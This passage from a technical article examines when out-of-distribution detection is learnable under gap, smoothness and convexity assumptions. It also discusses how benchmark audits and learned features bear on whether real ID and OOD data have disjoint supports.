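On $[0,1]$ with $C = 10$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this takes 4,000 cells. The proof's bound is $n = \frac{3}{B}\ln\frac{M}{\delta}$, or about 62 million samples for 99% confidence. With that many samples, a cell that touches the OOD support receives at most 39 on average, which is below the threshold of 77, while a cell with probability at least $\varepsilon/M$ receives 155 or more on average. The comparable bound for a smooth OOD density is about 1.2 million samples.

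#### One radius for both cases

The shrinking balls of the Devroye–Wise estimator also work in both cases, by a short calculation that Garov and Chaudhuri do not give. Let the radius be $r_n$, and let $v_d$ be the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions. If the OOD density is smooth, each ball contains OOD probability at most $C r_n^{\gamma}$ times its volume, so the $n$ balls together give

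$$R_{out} \le n\,C\,v_d\,r_n^{\,d+\gamma}.$$

If the ID density is smooth, the same quantity bounds the probability that any of the $n$ samples falls within $r_n$ of a given OOD point, and therefore the expected OOD risk.

Earlier, we needed $n r_n^d$ to tend to infinity for the ID risk to vanish. We now also need $n r_n^{d+\gamma}$ to tend to zero. Both conditions can hold because $\gamma$ is positive. In one dimension with $\gamma = 1$, the radius $n^{-2/3}$ meets both and gives an OOD risk of at most $2Cn^{-1/3}$. This bound depends only on $C$ and the sample size, so we can compute how many samples guarantee a low enough OOD risk, which was impossible with disjoint supports alone. However, with $C = 10$, it takes eight billion samples to bring the bound down to 1%.

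Knowing where the ID data lie makes detection much easier. Without a bound on the diameter of the ID support, Garov and Chaudhuri's learner first draws $\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$ samples and takes the smallest ball that is centred on the first sample and contains the rest. With probability at least $1-\delta/2$, this ball misses at most a fraction $\varepsilon/2$ of the ID data. For 1% risk and 99% confidence, this step takes about 1,060 samples. The learner then chooses its cell size to suit that ball and continues as if the data were bounded. It can finish on every domain, but the size of the ball depends on the domain, so detection is non-uniformly learnable.

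If a bound $R$ on the diameter is known, detection is uniformly learnable when either the ID or the OOD density is smooth. Without a known bound, detection is not uniformly learnable even when both densities are smooth. Garov and Chaudhuri prove the second result with the intervals $[0,3]$, $[10,13]$, $[20,23]$ and so on. Each interval is wide enough for a density with slope at most 1 to rise, fall and integrate to 1 within it. Any of these intervals can therefore hold ID data and any of the others OOD data, and a version of the no-free-lunch theorem for densities applies.

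Garov and Chaudhuri overstate how widely the smoothness condition holds when they suggest that most standard distributions for natural data, such as the Gaussian, beta and exponential, meet it. A Gaussian density is smooth, but its support is the whole space, which leaves no room for a disjoint OOD support. An exponential density jumps at zero, so it is not Hölder continuous on the whole line. Beta densities qualify if both parameters are above 1, since they then fall continuously to zero at both ends.

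### Convex ID supports

A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. If the ID support is convex, it contains the convex hull of the sample, which is the smallest convex set containing every sample point. Accepting every point in the hull as ID therefore has zero OOD risk. When the domain space contains every domain with disjoint supports and a convex ID support, the hull is $\mathcal{B}(S)$. The designer needs no constants such as $\tau$ or $C$.

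On a line, the hull is the interval from the smallest sample to the largest, which is the tightest-interval learner described earlier, and detection is uniformly learnable. About 1,060 samples are enough to keep ID risk within 1% with 99% confidence, regardless of the interval's location or length.

In the plane, the hull can exclude almost all ID data even when the support is convex. Suppose 99% of the ID data are uniform on a circle and the other 1% are uniform on the disc inside it, so the support is the whole disc. However many samples the learner draws, their hull is a polygon that touches the circle only at sample points. A new ID input on the circle has probability zero of landing on one of these points, so the ID risk stays at 99% or more. The hull is not even pointwise consistent here, although the rule with shrinking balls is.

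No other learner can guarantee success either. Theorem 8 of Garov and Chaudhuri shows that convex ID supports and disjoint supports together are not enough to make detection non-uniformly learnable in two or more dimensions. The proof cuts a thin slice from the edge of the disc with a straight line, which leaves the rest convex, and puts all the OOD data at one point of the missing arc. If the slice is thin enough, a learner can almost never tell from a sample that it is missing, so the argument about the invisible gap applies again.

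The published proof moves the ID probability from the slice to a point outside the disc, which makes the ID support non-convex. Spreading that probability over the rest of the ID data repairs the proof.

The difference between the line and the plane also follows from the closure condition that Ben-David and colleagues describe, at least for uniform learning. Intersections of convex sets are convex. Convex sets on a line are intervals, which have VC dimension 2, while those in the plane include all convex polygons, which have infinite VC dimension. Garov and Chaudhuri's theorem also rules out non-uniform learning.

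A known gap $\tau$ would remove this difficulty, because the learner could accept everything within $\tau$ of the hull. Suppose the disc has diameter 1 and the ID data are uniform on its edge, apart from a negligible share inside. With $\tau = 0.1$, the learner accepts the whole disc once all neighbouring samples on the edge are within about 74 degrees of each other. With 50 samples, the probability of this is above 99.9%.

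### Convex supports without heavy edges

The failure on the disc occurs only when ID data is concentrated on the disc's edge. Garov and Chaudhuri exclude this case by assuming that the ID distribution is absolutely continuous, meaning it has a density, so any set of zero volume has probability zero. The boundary of a convex set has zero volume, so all the ID probability lies in the set's interior. The density can be arbitrarily uneven and need not be smooth.

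The convex hull then gives a non-uniform learner. The proof uses Tukey depth. The depth of a point $x$ is the smallest ID probability on either side of any line through $x$ (in higher dimensions, any hyperplane). For a uniform distribution on a disc, the depth is one half at the centre and falls towards zero at the edge.

1. A point $x$ lies in the hull of the sample if every half-plane whose edge passes through $x$ contains a sample point. Otherwise, a line through $x$ would have no samples on one of its sides.

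2. If $x$ has depth at least $\lambda$, each of these half-planes has ID probability at least $\lambda$.

3. Half-planes have finite VC dimension, so a large enough sample hits every half-plane with probability at least $\lambda$ at once. Its hull then contains every point of depth at least $\lambda$.

4. Every interior point of the ID support has positive depth. As $\lambda$ tends to zero, the points with depth at least $\lambda$ therefore come to include all of the ID data, up to probability zero, and the ID risk tends to zero.

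The sample size depends on how quickly this last step happens. When ID data are uniform on a disc, a classical formula for random polygons gives the average fraction of the disc that the hull misses as about $3.38\,n^{-2/3}$. About 6,200 samples therefore reduce the expected ID risk to 1%. If most of the data lie in a thin ring near the edge, few points have much depth, and the learner needs more samples. Fresh ID data can still be used to check whether it has enough.

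No single sample size works for every such distribution, so detection is not uniformly learnable. To show this, Garov and Chaudhuri place a tiny disc at each corner of a regular polygon. Nearly all of the ID data can lie in any subset of these discs, with a very small probability spread over the convex region between them, and the OOD data lie in the remaining discs. With 1,000 corners and 100 samples, the earlier lower bound again gives an alpha-risk of about 0.4 on some domain.

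A bound on the diameter doesn't help, because a polygon with any number of corners fits into a disc of any size. (Their own polygon has sides of length 1 and so grows with the number of corners, but it can be shrunk without affecting the argument.)

### What the designer must know

The table collects the results. Every row also assumes disjoint supports, and "smooth" means Hölder continuous.

| Condition | Algorithm | Uniformly learnable? | Non-uniformly learnable? | Constants needed |
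|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap larger than $\tau$ | Balls of radius $\tau$ around samples | No | Yes | $\tau$ |
| Gap larger than $\tau$, bounded ID support | Balls of radius $\tau$ around samples | Yes | Yes | $\tau$, $R$ |
| Smooth OOD density | Small cells that contain a sample | Only with bounded ID support | Yes | $C$, $\gamma$ (and $R$ if uniform) |
| Smooth ID density | Small cells that contain many samples | Only with bounded ID support | Yes | $C$, $\gamma$ (and $R$ if uniform) |
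| Convex ID support on a line | Convex hull | Yes | Yes | None |
| Convex ID support in two or more dimensions | None can succeed on every domain | No | No | None would help |
| Convex ID support and an ID density, in two or more dimensions | Convex hull | No | Yes | None |

A learner cannot verify the gap $\tau$ or the smoothness of the OOD density from ID data, because its sample would look the same wherever the OOD data were. Examples of OOD inputs could refute a proposed value, as when an input 0.05 away from an ID input rules out a gap of 0.1. But they cannot confirm one, since the next unfamiliar source may lie closer to the ID data.

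The diameter bound $R$ concerns only the ID data, but a designer cannot confirm it from a sample either. One ID input in a billion may lie far from all the others and make the support much wider. But the learner can ignore inputs that rare, and the 1,060 samples described above are enough to find a ball that contains nearly all of the ID data. A designer therefore needs $R$ only to choose the sample size in advance.

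The smoothness of the ID density is harder to do without. If a gap cut into a smooth density is narrow enough, the sample will almost certainly miss the change. Any test that usually certifies the original density as smooth will then usually certify the altered one too, despite its sudden drop. If all the OOD data are in the gap, a learner that relies on the certificate will probably accept them as ID.

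Convexity is even harder to test. Suppose the ID data form two separate clusters, and we move one billionth of their probability to the space between and around them so that the support becomes convex. A sample of a million inputs has only a 0.1% chance of including a point from that space, so it cannot show whether the support is convex. The assumption matters because it rules out OOD data in the space between the clusters.

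If the designer is unsure of $\tau$, she can choose a smaller value. This keeps the OOD risk at zero but requires more samples, because halving $\tau$ multiplies the number of cells by about four in two dimensions and by about a thousand in ten. A larger $C$ is also safe for the smoothness conditions. Convexity has no constant to adjust, and if it fails, as in the earlier example with OOD data between two ID intervals, the hull of a large sample accepts every OOD input.

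## Whether real data and learned features have disjoint supports

All these guarantees require disjoint supports. Whether real data meet that requirement depends on what counts as ID and on whether the detector uses raw inputs or learned features.

### Far-OOD and near-OOD tasks

Fang and colleagues sort common image benchmarks into two kinds. In far-OOD tasks, the ID and OOD datasets differ in both content and style. For example, the ID data may be MNIST (handwritten digits) and the OOD data photographs of textures, scenes or the objects in CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 can also be the ID data, with MNIST or Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) as the OOD data. In near-OOD tasks, the datasets are similar in content or style. Examples are MNIST against Fashion-MNIST or the letters of Not-MNIST, and CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, which has small photographs of 100 other kinds of object.

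Fang and colleagues model far-OOD tasks by assuming a minimum distance between the supports of the in-distribution and OOD data, which makes detection learnable. They suggest that the densities overlap in some near-OOD tasks, so detection may not be learnable there, and they leave the feasibility of near-OOD detection as an open question. They did not measure the distance or the overlap. MNIST and Not-MNIST may well overlap, because a plain vertical stroke can be either the digit 1 or the letter I. But similarity alone does not imply overlap, since a clear photograph of a frog is never a photograph of a crocodile, however similar the backgrounds.

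Two sets of photographs are unlikely to have strictly disjoint supports. If sensor noise can give any pixel any value, however rarely, every possible image has positive probability in both sets, so the supports are identical. Overlap of this kind has too little probability to affect any measured risk. In practice, how much probability the ID and OOD distributions share matters more than whether their supports overlap at all.

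### ID objects in OOD datasets

Most benchmarks define OOD by class. When the ID data are ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, an image is OOD if it shows nothing from those classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked 400 random images from each of the usual OOD datasets against this definition. After setting aside unclear cases, they found ID objects in up to 59.5% of a dataset's remaining images.

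Some of the OOD classes were ID classes under another name. For example, the "hayfield" class in Places, a dataset of scenes, overlaps with ImageNet's "hay". Other OOD images also contained an ID object, as when an image of a striped texture showed a zebra. A detector that correctly accepts these images is marked wrong. In Species, a dataset of plants, animals and fungi, more than 85% of a strong detector's apparent false acceptances contained ID objects. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore built a cleaner dataset, NINCO, by inspecting every one of its 5,879 images, which cover 64 classes.

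In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) ran 21 detectors on the same kinds of dataset, using EVA02-L, a recent ImageNet classifier. The table compares the two sets of results. The last column gives the lowest share of images that any of the 21 detectors accepted, with thresholds set to accept 95% of ID images.

| OOD dataset | Images with an ID object | Images accepted by the best detector |
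|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 25.3% |
| Species | 57.0% | 40.2% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% | 30.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 33.1% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5.8% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 1.2% |

If the detector treated images with ID objects like ordinary ID images, it would accept 95% of them, and so at least 56% of Places. The best detector accepts only 25.3% of Places, so it must reject more than half of the Places images that show an ID object. An image can therefore share a class with ImageNet without resembling ImageNet's own images. The audit shows that the classes overlap, but not that the supports do. It also suggests that detectors respond partly to how a dataset was made. Rozumnyi and colleagues warn of this problem in benchmarks that take their OOD images from elsewhere.

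Garov and Chaudhuri give ImageNet and ImageNet-O as an example of geometrically separated data. But a fifth of the ImageNet-O images in the audit contained in-distribution objects, so that separation can't be inferred from the labels.

Later audits found similar problems. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) examined a benchmark for object detection, where a model must locate objects as well as name them, and found people and dining tables, both ID categories, in the OOD images. Visual inspection also has limits. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 3.1 million images for OOD research, reports that the dataset's creators reviewed many images by hand but could not tell breeds of wheat apart.

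A benchmark's designer can also create overlap by accident. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, investigated an AUC of 0.326, well below chance, on scanned documents. The supposed OOD class was memos, but the training data also included memos, so the detector correctly ranked them as familiar. Retraining without the memos raised the AUC to 0.911. Balachandran then checked 24 standard dataset pairs and found signs of this mistake only in CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, but attributes them to the difficulty of the task.

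### OOD objects in the ID dataset

Overlap can also arise because an ID dataset contains OOD images. An earlier project reannotated ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and assigned none of the 1,000 classes to 2,597 of them. Rozumnyi and colleagues had two annotators examine each of these images using reverse image search and a language model's description, and a third annotator joined them to settle disagreements. They found that 655 images showed something identifiable from outside the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb (a freshwater fish) that ImageNet labels an electric ray. Another 962 contained an ID object, and 980 remained ambiguous.

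The 655 images form a new OOD benchmark, Fi-ImageNet-1k. They are OOD by class, but the learning theory defines ID by source, and by that definition they are ID because they come from the same collection process as the rest of ImageNet. If the training images contain similar errors, and a user of the classifier later counts photographs of Denison barbs as OOD, the two distributions overlap, and the best decision depends on $\alpha$. However, the 655 images are only 1.3% of the validation set, so a detector could reject them all with an ID risk of 1.3%.

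### Features that discard the difference

Most detectors for images work with features, the numbers that a trained network computes from an image. ID and OOD inputs with disjoint supports can have overlapping features, because a network trained to separate ID classes needs to keep only the information that distinguishes those classes.

For example, let each input be a point $(x_1, x_2)$ in the plane. ID class A fills the square with $x_1$ and $x_2$ both between 0 and 1, and ID class B fills the square with $x_1$ between 2 and 3 and $x_2$ between 0 and 1. The OOD data fill two squares directly above these, with $x_2$ between 2 and 3. The ID and OOD supports are a distance of 1 apart, and a detector that rejects only inputs with $x_2 > 1.5$ classifies every input correctly.

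A network can tell A from B perfectly by $x_1$ alone, so suppose it learns the single feature $\phi(x) = x_1$. If each class and each OOD square is equally common, $\phi$ has the same distribution for ID and OOD data. Any detector that uses only $\phi$ then satisfies

$$R_{in} + R_{out} = 1,$$

and its AUC is 0.5. This would be true even if the designer knew the OOD distribution exactly, because the network has discarded the only coordinate that separated it from the ID data.

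Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, produced a similar failure with photographs. They trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) until it classified them with 95% accuracy, then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats' features. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from those of the ID classes, had an AUC of only 0.537.

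Overlap does not fully explain such a low score. Even if dogs and cats had identical features, a detector using this information could rank airplanes and trucks above both, which would give an AUC of about 0.83 if the three ID classes were equally common. The detector that was tested also had no information that the OOD inputs would resemble cats.

Li and colleagues tried to separate these two causes in networks trained on ImageNet-1k. To measure overlap, they trained a linear classifier on features from both ID and OOD images, which no real detector could do, and tested it on new images. The classifier still made errors on the harder OOD datasets. Its AUC was below 95% with the largest network, which had been pre-trained on internet-scale data.

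They call this error irreducible for any method based on features. That claim is too strong, because the experiment shows only that they found no linear rule that separates the features. A curved boundary might separate them. For example, a disc and a ring around it have disjoint supports, but no linear classifier can separate them.

Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the feature directions that worked best for a given OOD dataset raised AUC by more than 10 percentage points on average, compared with the ordinary version. But the best directions for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others, so a designer cannot choose them without knowing the OOD data in advance.

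Two other experiments suggest that missing knowledge is often the larger problem. In 19 of Balachandran's settings without the training mistake, a linear classifier with access to OOD labels reached AUCs between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without those labels matched it. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested models that match images with text, and let them compare each image with a list of names for OOD objects as well as the 1,000 ID names. The detectors accepted 58.6% of the Fi-ImageNet-1k images on average when a language model suggested the OOD names, but 13.8% when the list contained the correct ones. So the same features allowed a good detector, but ID data was not enough to identify it.

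### Distributions that a fixed score cannot detect

*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann et al., 2026) proves a limit on detectors that reduce each input to a fixed score $\phi(x)$. Suppose the score does not determine the input over some range of scores that ID data produce with positive probability. Then there are two distributions $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, different from each other and from $D_{in}$, that produce the same distribution of scores as $D_{in}$. Any test based on the score alone therefore flags inputs from $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ as often as it flags ID inputs.

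The proof groups ID inputs by their score, then moves some probability from one part of a group to another. This changes the distribution of inputs but not the distribution of scores. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath had shown in 2021 that one such distribution exists.

The distributions in this proof consist of ID inputs in new proportions, so they overlap with $D_{in}$ and the separate space excludes them. But the example with four squares shows that a distribution can also be undetectable when its support is disjoint from that of $D_{in}$. This happens whenever enough inputs outside the ID support have the same scores as ID inputs.

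To address this, Jaziri and colleagues replace the single score with many statistics from a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. They report that this matches or beats existing detectors. However, the proof also applies to a fixed list of statistics, so the list still has undetectable alternatives unless it uniquely identifies every input.

### Density models

A density model estimates how densely the ID data occupy each region of the input space. By 2019, several studies had found that rejecting inputs with low estimated density fails as a way to detect OOD inputs when the model is a deep generative model. For example, models trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images.

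*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) attributes this to the difference between high density and typicality. If an image consisted of 3,072 independent standard normal numbers, the density would be highest when they were all zero. But almost every image would lie between 53 and 58 units from that point, so an all-zero image would be very unusual. The paper proposes rejecting inputs whose density is unusually high or unusually low. This worked in many of the difficult cases, but results for the same pair of datasets varied drastically between models.

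Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) offered another explanation. As Fang and colleagues summarise it, small errors in the estimated density can make detection fail even if the ID and OOD distributions do not overlap. For example, if the ID data are uniform on $[0,1]$, a model might spread 99.9% of its probability evenly over that interval and the other 0.1% over $[2, 2.0001]$. This error lowers the model's average log-likelihood on ID data by only 0.001, so training would barely penalise it. But the model's density is 10 on the short interval and 0.999 on $[0,1]$. If the OOD data lie in the short interval, every OOD input gets a higher density than every ID input, and the AUC is 0.

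A typicality test would detect the unusually high density here. It would not help if the stray interval were about 0.001 long, because its density would match that of the ID data.

Later work found that better density models do not reliably detect out-of-distribution data better. Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian model to the features of ImageNet images, and detection improved steadily as they made the model less accurate by simplifying its covariance. For another type of model, trained on photographs of faces, a better fit did not consistently improve detection of CIFAR-10 images. The training loss of a modern diffusion model also failed as a detection score.

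Their simplest example draws ID data from a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD data from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. Ranking inputs by the true ID density gives an AUC of 0.855. A badly wrong model whose mean is far to the left assigns higher density to smaller numbers and reaches 0.921. But if the OOD mean were $-2$, the wrong model's AUC would fall to 0.079, while the true density would still give 0.855. The wrong model does better only because it suits one OOD distribution, so the example is a weak argument against accurate density estimation when the OOD distribution is unknown.

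### Why detectors score well despite the theorems

Current detectors do very well on some far-OOD tasks and much worse on near-OOD ones. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports results for two of the pairs that Fang and colleagues name, using CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) reports results for ImageNet-1k using the network ConvNeXtV2-B, with the network's largest output as the detector's score. The table also includes the best of the 21 detectors with EVA02-L. As before, the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs.

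| ID data | OOD data | AUC | OOD inputs accepted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST (far) | 1.000 | 0.0% | *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (near) | 0.918 | 37.3% | *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* |
| ImageNet-1k | iNaturalist plants (far) | 0.983 | 6.1% | *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* |
| ImageNet-1k | SSB-hard (near) | 0.841 | 53.0% | *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* |
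| ImageNet-1k | NINCO (near) | 0.967 | 16.9% | Rozumnyi and colleagues |
| ImageNet-1k | Fi-ImageNet-1k (near) | 0.842 | 65.0% | Rozumnyi and colleagues |

The theorems concern the worst domain in a domain space, so the high scores do not contradict them. A benchmark tests only a few domains, and none of those above has all its OOD data in a gap too narrow for the training sample to reveal. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may succeed because the benchmarks have favourable properties and the samples are closer to an average case than to the worst one. The results with EVA02-L support this, as the share of OOD images that the best detector accepts rises from 1.2% for iNaturalist plants to 65.0% for Fi-ImageNet-1k. Fi-ImageNet-1k is small, but its sampling error is less than 4 percentage points. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use whichever detector did best on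 each OOD dataset.

Another possible explanation is that learned features create a margin. Garov and Chaudhuri note that ID and OOD data may be well separated in the features of a suitably trained network. Continuous features cannot separate supports that overlap in the inputs, but they can widen a narrow gap. They can also discard irrelevant variation, which matters because the number of samples the ball rule needs grows quickly with dimension.

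This explanation fits MNIST against CIFAR-10, where the detector accepted almost no OOD images. It fits near-OOD tasks less well, and even on far-OOD tasks a margin may exist for one OOD dataset and not another. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports that on ResNet-50, an older ImageNet network, the Mahalanobis detector has an AUC of 0.898 on textures but only 0.637 on iNaturalist images.

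Many detectors also start with information that the theorems do not allow. CLIP's training data, for example, covered far more than the ten classes of CIFAR-10. ConvNeXtV2-B was pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, the larger collection from which the SSB-hard images come. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, the best detector for a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet-1k accepts 80.2% of OOD images, compared with 64.4% for the best network with broader pre-training. The networks also differ in size and design, so pre-training may not explain the whole difference.

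### What a test set can establish

If a detector rejected all 5,879 images in NINCO, we could say with 95% confidence that its OOD risk is below about 0.05% for OOD inputs drawn from the same distribution as NINCO. This bound would not cover OOD inputs from other sources, because Bitterwolf and colleagues chose NINCO's classes deliberately, and they point out that there is no way to sample at random from all the concepts a classifier might be shown.

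No finite test set can establish that the supports of even one pair of distributions are disjoint. The supports overlap if even one OOD input in a billion comes from the ID distribution, but a sample of a million would almost certainly contain no such input. A test set can refute disjointness if the same input appears in both the ID and the OOD data. If no input appears in both, the data are compatible with disjoint supports, because small enough balls around the ID inputs do not overlap those around the OOD inputs.
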